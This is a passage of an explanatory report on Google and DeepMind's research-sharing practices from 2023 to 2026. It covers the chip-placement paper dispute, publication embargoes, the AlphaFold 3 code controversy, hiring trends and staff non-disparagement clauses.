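On 20 September 2023 Nature warned readers that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. It retracted Kahng's commentary the next day, because he had changed his mind about the work. The journal then put the paper through a second peer review. In April 2024 its editors concluded that there was "little that actually needs correcting", according to Goldie and colleagues. That September the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors.

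In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov objected that the addendum added results for only one more secret design. A pre-trained model had also been released without its training data, so nobody could rule out that it had been trained on the designs later used to test it. Markov had helped to write *Stronger Baselines* and worked for Synopsys, a company that sells competing tools. Goldie and colleagues criticised him for disclosing neither fact. The ACM, which published his article, has since attached an expression of concern while it investigates the article's content and disclosures.

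A California judge tentatively allowed Chatterjee's whistleblower claims to proceed in July 2023, Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported. The parties settled in May 2024, so no court decided whether Google had fired him unlawfully. Nature has not retracted its paper. *Stronger Baselines* is public only because somebody leaked it, and no journal's reviewers have judged whether Google was right to turn it down.

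## Limits on publishing after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers to stop sharing new work outside the company for the time being. He said at the research division's quarterly meeting that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share a paper only after it had turned the work into a product. The Washington Post reported his remarks that May, citing two anonymous people who knew what he had said, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* repeated the Post's account without adding sources, so the evidence for the rule is fairly thin.

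Dean's complaint had some basis, since OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's transformer. But Google had said in 2018 that its purpose in publishing was to help more people build useful AI applications.

The rule delayed papers rather than banning them, but nobody can say in advance how long a product will take, and some research never becomes one. A study of how chatbots mislead people, for example, might have no product to wait for. Google did not change its pledge to match the rule, and its 2023 update still included the promise to publish research.

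Demis Hassabis had already hinted at a similar change at DeepMind. In *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, published by TIME in January 2023, he said "we have to start thinking about the freeloaders", meaning people who read research without contributing any. He included nation states but would not name them. ChatGPT may not have prompted the remark, because the interviewer later recalled meeting Hassabis in November 2022, a few weeks before the chatbot came out (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

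### The rules reported in 2025

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. This is better evidence than the two sources for Dean's meeting, but it is still insider testimony.

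The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers told the newspaper that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. It had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

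DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In Nolan's summary of the reply, DeepMind does not dispute the embargo.

After a six-month embargo, outsiders can read the same paper, although its authors may have lost credit to someone who published first. If the vetting stops a paper altogether, outsiders may never learn that the result exists. The reports do not include the number of papers delayed or stopped, so it is hard to tell how much research the public lost.

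Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that makes AI tools for scientists, told The Next Web that the restrictions marked "the end of an era of openness". She has an interest in openness because her firm benefits from other people's published research, but many university scientists share that interest.

### Rivals, reputation and safety

Withholding a paper for safety fits the promise to "responsibly share" research better than withholding it because of rivalry or reputation. In 2022, DeepMind debated whether to withhold its Chinchilla research, which showed that developers were training many leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that the company's internal ethics board had discussed whether releasing the work would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use it to build more powerful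 systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because, he said, "we weren't the only people to know". That is a sensible test, because withholding a dangerous idea does little good if other people already have it.

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further and said his company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful for that to be wise, Fox Business reported. If he is right, a laboratory should withhold its most powerful methods indefinitely. But under Dean's rule Google would release a method once it had a product, and under the later embargo DeepMind would release it after six months. A dangerous method is no safer once Google sells a product based on it, while a head start over competitors loses value with time, so both rules suggest that rivalry was the main motive. A short delay can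 serve safety when a paper exposes a flaw that engineers need time to fix, but only some papers do so.

Competition is a respectable motive for holding back papers. Google pays for the research, and a company that publishes while its competitors don't gives away more than it gets back. If it loses enough business, it may have less to spend on research. A six-month embargo probably counts as responsible sharing on a generous reading of the pledge, since the paper still comes out. Delaying a paper indefinitely until a product is ready is harder to defend, and it would have been more honest for Google to revise the pledge in 2023 than to keep printing it.

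Of the reasons for withholding a paper, protecting Google's reputation is the hardest to justify under the pledge. Suppose Google's researchers compare Gemini with a rival model on ten tasks and Gemini loses on six. If Google publishes only the papers on the four wins, each may be accurate, but a reader who sees all four will conclude that Gemini is the better model. A commercial embargo only delays what outsiders learn, but selective publication misleads them, which conflicts with the "integrity" Google named in the pledge. Selective publication is also worse than most of the edits made under the sensitive-topics review, which generally changed a paper's wording but not its main result.

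Google's reasons for holding back the papers on OpenAI's weaknesses are unclear, since the papers would have embarrassed a competitor and not Google. Managers may have feared that OpenAI would retaliate with papers about Gemini. They may also have worried that attackers would exploit the weaknesses, which would have been a fair reason to wait.

### What Google still publishes

The available counts do not show whether Google's output of papers fell after 2023, because they measure different things. The Washington Post counted nearly 500 studies since 2019 on Google Research's website, or roughly 120 a year. Google's own totals, on its publications page and in its 2025 progress report, cover other subjects and periods. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha that Sifted reported, but this measures influence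 in a single year.

Even a good yearly count of papers would not show the whole problem, because a laboratory can publish as many as before while withholding the most valuable ones. The share of drafts that internal reviewers delayed or refused would be more informative, but only Google could supply it.

Google also shares open-weight models, called Gemma. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the models on their own computers. Google built Gemma 4 from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Google DeepMind still listed Gemma among its models in November 2026. Open-weight models contribute to science because researchers can test them for bias, study their inner workings or retrain them without asking Google. But the weights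 do not show how Google made the model, which a research paper would normally describe.

People can use Gemini but not download it, so outsiders depend more on Google's technical and safety reports, which have sometimes come late. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had released its report on the safety risks of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

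### AlphaFold 3

The clearest example of partial sharing is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind developed with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent company. AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins, but AlphaFold 3 predicts how a list of molecules fit together, which can include proteins, DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It starts with a cloud of atoms and refines their positions over many steps, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). Google reported at least a 50% improvement over existing methods in predicting how proteins interact with other types of molecule.

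Nature published DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. DeepMind provided pseudocode, a description of the program's steps that a computer can't run, and a free web server for non-commercial research. The server limited each user to ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although one of the paper's central claims was that the model could predict their behaviour.

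Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, objected in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought this level of disclosure suited "an announcement on a company website" better than a scientific journal. They wrote that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and that even then nobody could be sure it matched the original. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had peer-reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

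Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the journal in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that its editors consider many factors when authors want to withhold code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", meaning the risk that someone could use the software to make a biological weapon. Google had consulted more than 50 experts about AlphaFold 3's capabilities and risks. But DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code, according to an opinion piece from ASBMB, an American society of biochemists. The company did cite commercial interests, saying that the server struck the right balance between protecting them and giving researchers access, according to a Nature news report that Human Progress quotes. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

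DeepMind gave way within days and promised a release within six months. It met that deadline on 11 November 2024, when it released the inference code, which runs the trained model. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature later that month, recorded the release.

| | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Pseudocode only | Working inference code |
| Weights | Withheld | Available to academics on request |
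| Where scientists could run it | Google's server, ten predictions a day | Their own computers as well |
| New drug-like molecules | Excluded | Possible with the released model |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold 3's code carries a non-commercial licence. The licence protects Isomorphic from competitors but would do little to deter someone who wanted to make a weapon. Checking that people who request the weights are academics could guard against both.

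Google could have kept AlphaFold 3 entirely secret, and the server was useful to biologists without powerful computers. By the end of 2024, academics had most of what they needed to test the paper's claims. But they got it six months after publication and after a public protest. With AlphaFold 2, anyone could download both the code and the model.

### The hiring data

Publishing rules also matter to scientists, who build careers on published work. In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where technical staff work, gave Fortune figures on hiring at AI companies. Google DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had fallen from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers thought the rules might have made the lab less attractive.

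That is plausible, but a falling share does not prove that DeepMind hired fewer people. If a company makes 49 of a region's 100 hires in one period and 56 of 300 in another, its share drops from 49% to just under 19% even though it hired more people. Zeki estimated that DeepMind's competitors grew faster, with research and engineering staff increasing by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, though OpenAI and Anthropic started from a much smaller base.

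Another of Zeki's measures does point to trouble at DeepMind itself. The laboratory hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The high figure came just after Dean announced his rule, which evidently didn't drive people away at once. The people who left also had other reasons. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, shares in companies that had yet to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Tech Brew's *Google’s AI godfathers are logging off* cites reports that researchers resented Google for selling scarce computing power to other laboratories, and Fortune (2026) blamed stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout.

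Limits on publishing are also unlikely to be the main reason people left, given where they went. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. By 2023, OpenAI had also decided to share less research, so a scientist who mainly wanted to publish freely would have had little reason to move there.

If the embargo on generative AI papers drove people out, departures should be higher in that field than elsewhere. Zeki found some sign of this, since specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But rivals were also competing hard for those skills. Zeki's data, compiled from public information about 20,900 people at ten companies, shows where people moved but not why. One former engineer told Nolan that a reason for the discontent was that people who had joined a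 research laboratory "were asked to build products for Google". That complaint is related to the publishing rules, but lifting them would not resolve it.

Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a company, Discovery Loop. On the same day, Hassabis announced that he would give up daily control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

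### The non-disparagement dispute

Outsiders usually learn about a withheld paper from a current or former employee of the company. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had contracts that could discourage them from speaking. One contract the newspaper had seen included a non-disparagement clause, which barred the employee from criticising the employer, even after leaving, with no end date. These details come from Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's story.

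Staff had started checking their contracts after two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens joined an internal online discussion, where some criticised the clause and others posted emoji alluding to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Two current employees told the Post anonymously that such terms made it harder to inform the public about the possible consequences of AI. One said that the public "deserves to know" and often had no other way to learn about harms, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

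Google replied that it does not enforce such restrictions against former employees, and said it encouraged open discussion of safety and had internal channels for raising concerns. It had already removed the post-employment restrictions from contracts for new staff. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, it had not changed the older contracts, and staff wanted it to do so.

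The staff's request to delete the clause is reasonable. Google loses little by deleting it if it does not intend to use it, while former employees who rely on the company's assurance risk a later management changing its mind. The clause might be unenforceable, but few researchers would want to test that in court against Google. One employee told the Post that if Google can't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". There is no public evidence that Google has used the clause against anyone for discussing a withheld paper, and the scientists who described the embargo in 2025 spoke to the Financial Times despite whatever their contracts said.
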